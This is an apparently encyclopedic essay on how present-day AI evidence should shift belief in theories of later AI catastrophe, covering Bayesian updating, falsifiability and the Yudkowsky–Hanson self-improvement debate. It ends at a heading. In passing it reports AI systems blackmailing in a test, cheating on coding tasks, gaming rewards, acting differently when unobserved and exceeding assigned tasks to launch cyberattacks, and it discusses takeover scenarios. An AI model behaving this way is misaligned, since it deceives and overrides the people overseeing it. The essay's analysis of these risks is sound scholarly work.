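# What Present-Day AI Can Tell Us About Theories of Later AI Catastrophe

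## What the theories claim and how evidence is weighed

Theories of AI catastrophe describe how artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many are mainly about systems that do not exist yet. Here, a *later-outcome theory* is one whose main claims are about what happens once AI is transformative (changing the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) or beyond human control. A *near-term observation* is anything people see before that point, such as a model's behaviour, an experimental result, an incident, or the pace of progress. People who study AI risk disagree about how much near-term observations should change anyone's confidence in a later-outcome theory.

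The disagreement has sharpened because today's models mostly behave well. Evan Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he wrote that most current large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly pursue the aims their developers intended. Some researchers have drawn large conclusions from this good behaviour. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw no point in further speculative work on alignment.

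Others think good behaviour at this stage shows very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue this in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a hypothetical AI that deeply wants to help people with one whose odd drives happen to line up with helpfulness under normal conditions. Both would act helpfully in typical cases, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour in those cases.

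### The theory, a milder version and a rival

The book is the best-known statement of a later-outcome theory. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out its chapters in order, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, reduced its central argument to four premises in a talk of December 2025. Put together, and with the book's point about testing added, the claims are roughly these:

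1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, and nobody can read a system's motives off the numbers.
2. That procedure selects for outward behaviour. An AI built by anything like current techniques will therefore end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour.
3. What such an AI would most want is a world containing almost nothing that humans value.
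4. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would be able to get what it most wants, and humanity would die as a side effect.
5. Engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat them. The methods then have to work, on the first try, on an AI strong enough to win.

Claim 2 rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection led our ancestors to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness. Once their descendants had the technology, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Claims 3 and 4 do not require malice, just as humans clear orangutans' forests for the land even though most people wish orangutans well. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to guess how humanity would lose. They separate "hard calls" about how it would happen from "easy calls" about the outcome, much as one can be sure that a strong chess engine will beat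 a human without knowing what moves it will play.

Present evidence bears fairly directly on claims 1 and 2 because they are about methods in use now, whereas claims 3 to 5 are about an AI that nobody has built. A theory that confidently predicts an outcome but not the path to it also makes few predictions that can be checked before the outcome, which is one reason critics say nobody can test it.

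Someone can worry about the same outcome with far less confidence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

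Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the overall probability is the product of all six. Carlsmith's estimate came to about 5%, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. A worried person can arrive at a small number this way, because six steps that are each 60% likely, given the earlier ones, multiply to less than 5%.

Carlsmith's version also puts less weight on a sudden leap in ability or a single actor coming to dominate the world. In the later talk he found it plausible that AIs will have alien motives (claim 2) but rejected the inference from this to doom. An AI with strange motives will do strange things on *some* unfamiliar inputs. It will cause a catastrophe only if it goes wrong on the inputs that matter, and in a way that involves seizing power. An AI may be unfit to rule the universe and still be a safe assistant that follows instructions and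 lets people correct it.

The main rival view is that people can make AI safe step by step, as they did with cars and planes, by releasing successive versions, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) spend most of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on claim 2 and what they see as the lack of evidence for it, but they also use this view to reject claim 5. They see no sharp line between the time before AI could defeat humanity and the time after. They see a long middle stretch, which they illustrate with Microsoft, a company that would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They argue that AIs in that stretch will show their faults while people can still correct them. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, gives reasons to expect that no single new model will leap past it, including the capital a new model needs, the slow pace of improvement during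 training, and how smooth progress has been so far.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave the view a more specific goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that researchers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Leike thinks this is in sight, partly because simple corrections worked well on the models of 2025. He also concedes that the field is still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce, and that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't.

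This rival view concerns what determines the risk, and someone who holds it may still think the risk is large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI and is not fixed in advance. He has nonetheless put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he still finds the best practice at Anthropic badly inadequate. The two hardly differ on the observation itself, but they disagree about how much anyone can infer from it about future systems.

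What counts as "near-term" also changes over time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that by late 2026, AI systems were helping to develop their own successors, and a group of AI agents had gone beyond its assigned tasks to launch cyber activity against unrelated targets. Amodei dates the latest acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. Much of this would have counted as future AI when Carlsmith wrote in 2021, and he noted then that when dangerous systems arrive affects how much evidence present ones can give about them.

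### Bayes' rule

The standard tool for working out how far an observation should move a belief is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing an observation, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival theory is true.

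Suppose someone gives the later-outcome theory a prior probability of 20%, and new models then behave well for a year. If such a year had a probability of 40% under the theory and 80% under its rival, the Bayes factor is 40/80, or one half, usually expressed as a factor of 2 against the theory. The odds of the theory being true fall from 1:4 to 1:8, which is a probability of one in nine, or about 11%.

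Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the inputs here. They argue that an AI with alien drives would also look helpful in ordinary use, so a quiet year might have a probability of 90% under their theory and 95% under the rival. With those numbers, the 20% falls only to about 19%. Two people can accept the same observation and the same rule and still end up far apart because they disagree about these two conditional probabilities, which are the subject of most of the argument over present-day evidence.

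The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate how strong the evidence must be to produce a given change in belief. A fall from 40% to 8% implies a combined Bayes factor of almost 8 against the theory, and a fall from 50% to 5% implies 19. Dalrymple's revision corresponds to a factor somewhere between these, if observations alone produced it. That would be strong evidence to draw from the behavior of weak systems, though some of the change may have come from reconsidering the arguments.

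These sums treat the rival as the only alternative, which is a simplification because there are several. An observation can be strong evidence against the version of the theory on which doom is nearly certain, but little evidence against Carlsmith's.

### Direction, strength and weight

People often say that there is "evidence against" a theory, or "no evidence" for it, without saying which of several things they mean. The simplest is the direction of the evidence. A Bayes factor above 1 favours the theory, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Another is the strength of the evidence, which is greater the further the factor is from 1. A factor of 10 against the theory would reduce a 20% prior to a little over 2%, while a factor of 2 against it would reduce the same prior to 11%.

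In the December 2025 talk, Carlsmith complained that some people revise their beliefs sharply when a model misbehaves but not at all when models behave well. His example was Sydney, the erratic early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Anyone who became more worried after seeing Sydney, he argued, should have become less worried as later models failed to resemble it. He is right about the direction of the change, because if an incident would raise the probability of the theory, its absence must lower it.

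The absence of an incident need not lower confidence in a theory by as much as the incident would raise it. If an incident has a 30% chance of occurring in a given year under the theory and a 10% chance under its rival, a 20% prior for the theory rises to about 43% if the incident occurs and falls to about 16% if it doesn't. Someone who reacts strongly to incidents and weakly to their absence may therefore be reasoning well, as long as the absence lowers their confidence at least a little.

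Evidence can also be judged by its amount, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called its *weight*. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he observed that the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. Weight instead compares the total amounts of relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but on his account it always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*, by William Peden, gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow will not be windy. Hearing it lowers the probability of wind but increases the weight of the evidence about tomorrow's wind.

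Weight can also grow while the probability ends up unchanged. If the person who started at 20% and fell to 11% then makes an observation with a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of the theory, their probability returns to 20%, but it now rests on two more observations. A newcomer who has never looked into the subject might also say 20%, but that figure would usually be easier to shift. Carlsmith described his own 5% as "highly-unstable", as one would expect of a number with little weight.

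Keynes was unsure how much the idea of weight mattered, and he warned that only in some cases can anyone say which of two arguments has more of it. Weight also may not always rise with new evidence. Peden reports that Jochen Runde, another writer on Keynes, observed that Keynes simply assumes it does. If weight is a balance of knowledge against ignorance, a discovery could lower it by revealing more ignorance than anyone had counted. Seeing a model do something its developers can't explain might have that effect.

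The distinction matters for AI because millions of people talk to chatbots every day. If an uneventful conversation is almost equally probable whichever view is right, its Bayes factor is very close to 1, so it is very weak evidence against the theory. Nor can anyone simply multiply a million such factors together, because the conversations come from a handful of models with similar training and are far from independent. One well-chosen test, whose likely result differs between the two views, could move the odds further than all of these conversations.

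### The theory, the theorist and the argument

An observation can be evidence about whether a theory is true, how far to trust the person who proposed it, or whether the argument for it works. Barnett and colleagues make a criticism of each kind in their essay, and each has different consequences.

They write that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although the theory would most naturally lead one to expect it. This observation belongs in the Bayes factor, and its strength as evidence depends on whether they are right about what the theory leads one to expect. Even a good observation of this sort may bear on only part of the theory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. In the chain of six steps at 60%, for example, if an experiment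 made one step certain and left the others unchanged, the total probability would rise from just under 5% to just under 8%.

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. If so, that is a reason to trust their forecasts less, but it has no effect on what a superintelligence would do. The objection should therefore matter a good deal to a reader who believes the theory because Yudkowsky and Soares do, and much less to one who has checked the reasoning independently.

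They attack the evolutionary analogy, which is an argument for claim 2. Natural selection, they point out, can act only on the genome, which contains nothing of what a creature learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a model, directly adjusts every one of the model's numbers. If this difference is as important as they think, claim 2 loses much of its support. The claim could still be true for some other reason, so its probability should drop only to what it would have been without the analogy, which may be low but is not zero.

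A discovery can undermine one argument for a conclusion without affecting another. According to Transformer, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether an AI could be made to understand human values. Language models have since learned to understand them fairly well from human writing, which weakens any argument that relied on AI failing to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a different premise, that an AI may know what people value and still act on other motives. In the supplement to their book, they cite chatbots that encourage a user's delusions but call such behavior harmful when asked about it in the abstract.

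## Whether a theory of later catastrophe can be tested early

Barnett and colleagues also have a broader objection, which would stand even if the evolutionary analogy were sound. They argue that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts nothing that anyone could check before a superintelligence exists, and that its forecast is therefore not credible. The argument has five steps, the third of which they leave mostly implicit:

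1. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that AIs trained by anything like current methods will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.
2. A forecast about systems that nobody has built is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it.
3. A theory about how AI training works gets that evidence by making predictions about systems that people can already examine.
4. This theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems.
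5. It is therefore "functionally unfalsifiable", and nobody has good reason to believe its forecast.

They would accept research on present models that shows the failures one would expect from the theory, and they call it unreasonable to demand that anyone produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment has a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, but almost no such research.

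Yudkowsky and Soares would reject step 4. In their online supplement they list six kinds of misbehaviour in existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks, and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. They write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are recognisably human, so the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead. But if the list can count against alien drives, present models do provide evidence about the theory, and step 4 is false for at least that part of it. The charge of untestability applies better to the theory's claims about what happens once an AI can defeat humanity.

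Barnett and colleagues also compare suspecting friendly AIs of hidden motives to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence. This is good advice about coworkers, but it has little to do with testability, since a laboratory could test the cookies. The cookies' arrival is no evidence against poison, because a poisoner is at least as likely as a kind colleague to bring them. The suspicion is absurd because people know from long experience of offices that poisoners are very rare. The comparison therefore depends on a prior, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AIs on which to base one.

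### The asteroid and the burning room

A more demanding version of the charge is based on the confidence of some of the theory's supporters. The forum post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposed that an AI company publicly stake its reputation on a falsifiable claim about its ability to control AI. In the comments, 1a3orn replied that worried people needn't wait for a company, because they could make surprising predictions of their own about something other than doom. On 1a3orn's reading, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts the chance of doom above 99% based on a deep insight into the nature of intelligence. 1a3orn argued that a causal model good enough to justify that number should also give some "tight predictions" about the years before, and knew of none.

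1a3orn gave the example of someone forecasting that an asteroid was about to destroy civilisation. People would want to know where in the sky to look for it before they moved into underground bunkers, and it would be odd if the forecaster knew about the impact and nothing else. 1a3orn added that people in the past who didn't ask for this kind of evidence would have sold all their possessions on the word of one prophet or another.

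The requirement is reasonable if it isn't applied too broadly. An astronomer who knows an asteroid's path can say where it will be next month but may not know its colour. Some outcomes are also easier to predict than the steps leading to them. No physicist can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a quintillion. The chess engine that Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison is another example.

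In both of these examples, though, the confidence comes from earlier trials. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of similar atoms, and strong chess engines have beaten a great many people. The asteroid, by contrast, might be the first that anyone has seen hit an inhabited planet, but astronomers could still be sure of the impact because the same mechanics has correctly predicted the paths of many other bodies. Step 3 is therefore too narrow. A theory of AI catastrophe could be supported by something other than earlier AI systems, but it does need to have made correct predictions somewhere.

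1a3orn's argument is also weaker against less confident forecasts. Another commenter in the thread observed that most people who want to slow AI down claim that the chance of catastrophe is at least 5%, or that nobody knows the chance, rather than that it is 90%. Someone who says 5% isn't claiming to have a model that predicts the future precisely, so they should be expected to make fewer predictions than someone who says 99%.

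The main reply to 1a3orn in the thread, probably by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a cartoon about a dog in a burning room. The people who fear for the dog predict that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and brighter, and the dog will eventually burn to death. Compared with someone who expects the fire to go out, they have made several risky predictions that are coming true. Another onlooker agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive. Nothing that has happened so far could show whether this onlooker or the people who fear for the dog are right. The reply concludes that "falsifiability is relative", because a prediction tests a theory only against rivals that predict something else.

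The reply applies this to AI. People worried about catastrophe had predicted that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a human can) would arrive within their lifetimes. They expected it to act as an agent rather than a tool, and to be one general system rather than a collection of specialised ones. If these predictions came true, they would refute people who had denied them, but not people who had accepted them all and still expected a good outcome.

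Other commenters objected that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made much the same predictions in the 1990s, and 1a3orn agreed that the predictions were not specific to MIRI. This objection weakens the worried side's claim to special insight, but it fits the point about relativity. If people with different views about doom made the same prediction, its success is little evidence about doom. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has spent years arguing with Yudkowsky about how AI will develop. As one commenter noted, both think AI could destroy humanity, so a test that favored one of their models over the other would do little to settle whether it will.

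The next point in the reply is that falsifiability is also symmetric. If nothing so far could test the theory of doom against the theory that things will go well, then nothing so far could test the optimistic theory against the theory of doom either. Kokotajlo made this point more generally in a comment under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, after a dispute with Barnett. He wrote that calling a theory X unfalsifiable is only shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, in which case Y is equally unfalsifiable.

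How often the two sides agree about the present can partly be measured. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorted each premise by type, such as a current fact, a forecast or a causal belief. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found contradictory conclusions in 82% of them. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the state of the technology but not about how fast it would improve or whether people could recover from its failures.

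We would expect this if the symmetry reply is right, but it doesn't show that the two theories have done equally well so far. Two people may both accept a fact today even though one of their theories had made it very unlikely. To find out whether that happened, we have to check what each theory implied before anyone knew the fact.

### What the symmetry reply leaves open

Suppose that two theories agree about everything up to now. Under both, the next model has a 90% probability of passing its safety tests, and it passes. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so someone who gave the theory of catastrophe a probability of 2% beforehand still gives it 2%, and someone who started at 60% stays at 60%. A hundred more such results would not bring their estimates any closer.

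Because of this symmetry, present data cannot decide between the theories, but they need not be equally probable. A theory that the sun will vanish next Tuesday predicts the same observations through Monday night as a theory that it won't, yet nobody considers the two equally likely. Kokotajlo accepts this. He thinks critics who argue "X is unfalsifiable, therefore not-X" should instead say that they prefer not-X on priors, or because they defer to someone else, and that they expect to keep preferring it because no evidence is coming that would change their minds.

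"Unfalsifiable" sounds like a neutral rule of method that disqualifies a theory before anyone has looked at its content, but a critic who restates the charge as "improbable to begin with" has to give reasons, for instance from the safety record of earlier technologies. The defender, meanwhile, has blocked a bad inference but gained no support for the theory. Kokotajlo's comparison with the burning room already assumes that AI resembles a fire more than a prophecy, and the reply under the forum post says openly that this is the crux.

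His definition also differs from the usual one, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In Popper's sense, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. This doesn't depend on the theory's rivals, and one theory can be falsifiable when its rival is not. Popper's example, quoted in *Karl Popper summoning demons*, is the theory that some sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right way at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. Nobody could refute this, because after any number of failures there would be other couplets to try. But a single success would confirm it and refute the claim that no such spell exists.

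The claim that some AI will one day kill everyone has the same form as the claim about the spell. One catastrophe would prove it, but no number of safe years could disprove it. The book makes the narrower claim that *if* anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. If someone built one that way and people survived, that claim would be false, so the theory is falsifiable by Popper's standard. Its critics' real objection is that the decisive test comes last and might kill the people running it, which is presumably why they wrote "functionally".

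### From Popper to Lakatos

Barnett and colleagues also say that the book's methods are closer to theology than to science. They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ideal, immensely powerful beings that do not exist, in a way that cannot be tested. They distinguish this from merely being wrong. They regard belief in a flat Earth as wrong but not theological, because it at least starts from observations.

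Popper proposed falsifiability to distinguish empirical science from everything else. He did not think that unfalsifiable claims were always false. Few philosophers of science now accept his criterion in its strict form, partly because it excludes claims that plainly belong to science. *Falsificationism is false* gives the example that life exists somewhere else in the universe. However many barren planets astronomers examine, the next one might be inhabited, so no search could refute the claim.

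Dividing theories by whether they are falsifiable also ignores how well supported they are. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* instead describes a gradation along which theories move as evidence comes in. Atomic theories were plausible speculation without significant evidence until the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and no simple test would have shown where they belonged. This precedent only partly helps Yudkowsky and Soares, because although atoms turned out to exist, someone who was 99% sure of a particular atomic theory in 1700 would have been overconfident.

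A further problem with strict falsification is that theories rarely make predictions without other assumptions. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity implied. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where their calculations had put it. They also supposed that an unseen planet explained a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but they never found one. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the discrepancy.

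The philosopher Imre Lakatos concluded that one should judge a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme, rather than a single theory at one moment. A programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. It is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as with Neptune. It is *degenerating* if the adjustments only accommodate known facts.

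A degenerating theory of AI catastrophe would be fairly easy to recognise. Each generation of models would behave better than the theory's supporters had expected. Each time, the supporters would reply that the dangerous level of ability must be higher, or that the models were only pretending, and neither reply would produce a new prediction. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of almost exactly this. They say the two have answered every apparent challenge by claiming that their views were always compatible with it, which leaves a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". This objection is better than the charge of unfalsifiability because readers can check it against what people wrote and when.

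A theory that says models are only pretending to behave well can still make testable predictions. If models behave well only because they expect someone to be watching, they should behave worse when they have good reason to think nobody is. Researchers can look for that difference in present systems, and a supporter of the theory who predicts it in advance risks being wrong.

The prediction also has to be one that rivals did not make. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues disputed that MIRI or Yudkowsky deserved credit for foreseeing the kinds of misbehaviour seen in today's models. Researchers already knew that a system which learns from rewards may find an unwanted way to earn them. In a 1998 paper, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.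 If people with no theory of catastrophe already knew about such failures, finding more of them in language models does little to support such a theory.

The rival view can degenerate as well. Its supporters might keep describing each serious incident as an isolated fault that the next version will fix, even as the incidents get worse. Lakatos gave no rule for when to abandon a degenerating programme, and some have recovered, so failing his test is a reason to gradually lower one's confidence in a view but does not refute it.

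### Testing a theory whose holders make no predictions

Supporters of a theory sometimes decline to make near-term predictions, saying that the theory is about something else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects powerful AI to be a different kind of system from today's language models, did this in an exchange with Christiano about whether AI's final rise in ability would be sudden. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. People don't consider that a flaw in the law.

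Christiano replied that he treats what other people say as a source of hypotheses and updates his confidence in them as evidence arrives, whether or not anyone has made formal predictions. He also thought Byrnes's view implied more than Byrnes allowed, because if the decisive change comes suddenly from a new kind of AI, older kinds must not have already transformed the world. That view must therefore become less probable at some point as the economic impact of language models grows, even if its holder never specifies that point.

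A Bayes factor depends on how probable an observation is under a theory, whether or not its proponents have published an estimate of that probability, and this weakens the charge of unfalsifiability. Without a published estimate, critics have to make their own, and they may credit the theory with a prediction it doesn't make. Barnett and colleagues make such an estimate when they say that the theory would most naturally lead one to expect plotting in today's chatbots. A comment under their essay disputes this, arguing that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable.

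Both sides would learn more from an observation if they had made different predictions about it beforehand. Kokotajlo calls it exciting progress when people discover that two theories make different predictions and define the difference precisely enough to bet on it. The post that began the asteroid exchange, *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, asks for a testable claim about controlling AI that a company would be willing to make. The claim must also provide strong evidence about whether extreme precautions are necessary and get the attention of the public and politicians. The post's author doubted that any company would agree, since it would have nothing to gain.

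One commenter thought that Microsoft had already come close with Bing's chatbot. Microsoft had promised an advanced technique to stop users from getting the chatbot to say bad things, but users easily got it to threaten them. The failure was public and undeniable, but it was weak evidence about the need for extreme precautions. People who expect developers to find and fix faults one version at a time would expect some early versions to fail, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect repairs to work on a system that weak.

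## When a theory is about systems that do not exist yet

Byrnes's comparison with the conservation of energy is one version of a common defence. When today's AI behaves in a way that seems to count against a theory, the theory's supporters reply that it was about a different kind of system. A theory's *scope* is the range of systems and situations it makes claims about. Evidence from outside that scope can't refute the theory, just as a mild winter in Lisbon can't refute a theory of Arctic ice.

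A theory can be right about everything in its scope and still mislead people about what happens first. Yudkowsky gave an example in a 2021 written dialogue with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. A startup prepares for the exciting problem of serving a million users, but fails earlier because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. Its beliefs about serving a million users might all be correct, but it wrongly assumed it would get that many. An assumption like this, that a particular system is the kind a theory describes, is a *bridging premise*. Without one, we can't use a theory to forecast anything about a particular AI.

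### Self-improvement and the 2008 debate

The best-documented case in AI concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved AI then makes further improvements. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog in late 2008. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky thought AI would probably at some point go through a jump in ability that took weeks or hours and happened in one AI rather than across the whole economy. He called this fast, local jump "FOOM". His reasoning began with an ordinary programming task, in which someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one and become better at every later task, including improving itself again.

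Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the holder spends the interest each year, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly interest and t is time. If the holder buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why past trends might be a bad guide to self-improving AI, though he didn't think they could describe a real one. Human knowledge has grown for thousands of years while human brains stayed roughly the same, but in a self-improving AI the equivalent of the brain would change too. He expected such a process either to take off or to fizzle out, as when a program rewrites itself once, runs 50% faster and never improves again. Steady, moderate growth seemed unlikely to him because it would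 need diminishing returns of exactly the right size.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades. He pointed out that people had already tried using tools to build better tools. Douglas Engelbart's team tried this with computers in the 1960s, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team then lost most of its funding, and its tools never made it radically more productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

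Hanson also argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, so people should apply them to distant, unfamiliar matters only after they have proved useful on nearby ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson granted that some imaginary observers of the early Earth might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. That concession means his rule would sometimes leave people unprepared for the largest changes, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of the many untested abstractions to trust.

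Yudkowsky also described some outcomes that his analysis allowed. In the route to superintelligence that worried him most, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is less smart than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand how intelligence works, and then advances rapidly. On another route, the AI can't redesign itself, and researchers improve it step by step, perhaps as far as average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this less likely, and said that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". He also predicted that such an AI would *not* continue smoothly past the smartest humans without understanding its own workings and without an intelligence explosion.

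### Deep learning came first

Events have mostly followed the route that Yudkowsky considered less likely. Researchers trained neural networks with more and more computing power, and the networks became capable without redesigning themselves. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the book's predictions that can now be checked against evidence. Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, would not lead to intelligent machines. He was less accurate about computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996. The networks that succeeded after 2012 needed vastly more, and from 2012 to 2020 the computing power used to train such systems doubled about every six months.

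Yudkowsky had also expected that different AI systems would have great difficulty sharing what they had learned or benefiting from each other's improvements. Hanson thought that designs would converge, as they have in most technologies, and that this would make sharing easy. Most leading systems now use one basic design, the transformer, and researchers routinely adapt networks trained for one purpose to another.

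These two predictions were part of the case for a *local* explosion. One AI in a basement can overtake everyone else if hardware hardly matters and improvements don't spread. This is much harder for an AI that needs a warehouse of expensive chips and whose rivals can copy its improvements. So the failed predictions weakened some of the premises that Yudkowsky needed to get from "an AI can improve itself" to "one AI will suddenly overtake the rest of the world", as well as showing that something else happened first.

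In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky said that his arguments about self-improvement had not been "false about their domain of supposed application", but that other things were also true and happened first. He said that people could get powerful abilities without self-improvement by putting 10,000 of Google's AI chips to work on a problem. He blamed himself for concentrating on the most interesting way AI might advance quickly and missing a duller way that came sooner. On this account, his mistake had made him too cautious in estimating how fast AI would progress.

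Soares and Bensinger offer a similar defence in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*. They say that around 2008 MIRI was arguing against people who thought AI could never go far beyond humans, or that growth would continue as usual even if it did. They still think MIRI's important conclusion was correct, that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans behind, and this conclusion didn't require self-improvement to come before a catastrophe. They accept that MIRI's staff were slow to see how far deep learning might go and "lose Bayes points" for this. Soares recalls that in January 2015 he gave deep learning a 10–40% chance of going all the way to AGI.

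A review under their post disputes this history. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, intended to *build* a self-improving "seed AI", and in 2006 it asked for money on its website to do so. People who plan to build a certain kind of system presumably think it is a likely way to get to AGI, so the institute had accepted the bridging premise as well as the theory.

In 2021 Yudkowsky said he had always presented self-improvement as the way an already capable AI would go much further, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. His posts from 2008 only partly support this. In one passage, he expected the real explosion once an AI was smart enough to do AI research. But in the route he feared most, self-improvement begins below the human level and carries the AI up to it. The scope he gave the theory in 2008 was therefore wider than he remembered thirteen years later.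 He needn't have been dishonest, since few people remember exactly what they once left open, but the difference is a good reason to take a theory's scope from what its supporters wrote before the observation.

The central claim about self-improvement is only now becoming testable. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* includes the view that an early, partial form already exists, because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code. But humans are still involved, and people disagree about how small their role must become before the process counts as recursive self-improvement. An organiser of a research workshop on the subject told Foom that self-improvement was still at "an early stage". If AI systems come to do nearly all AI research, and their abilities still rise only gradually to well above those of the best humans, the theory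 will have failed under the conditions it was meant to describe.

### Ngo's missing premise

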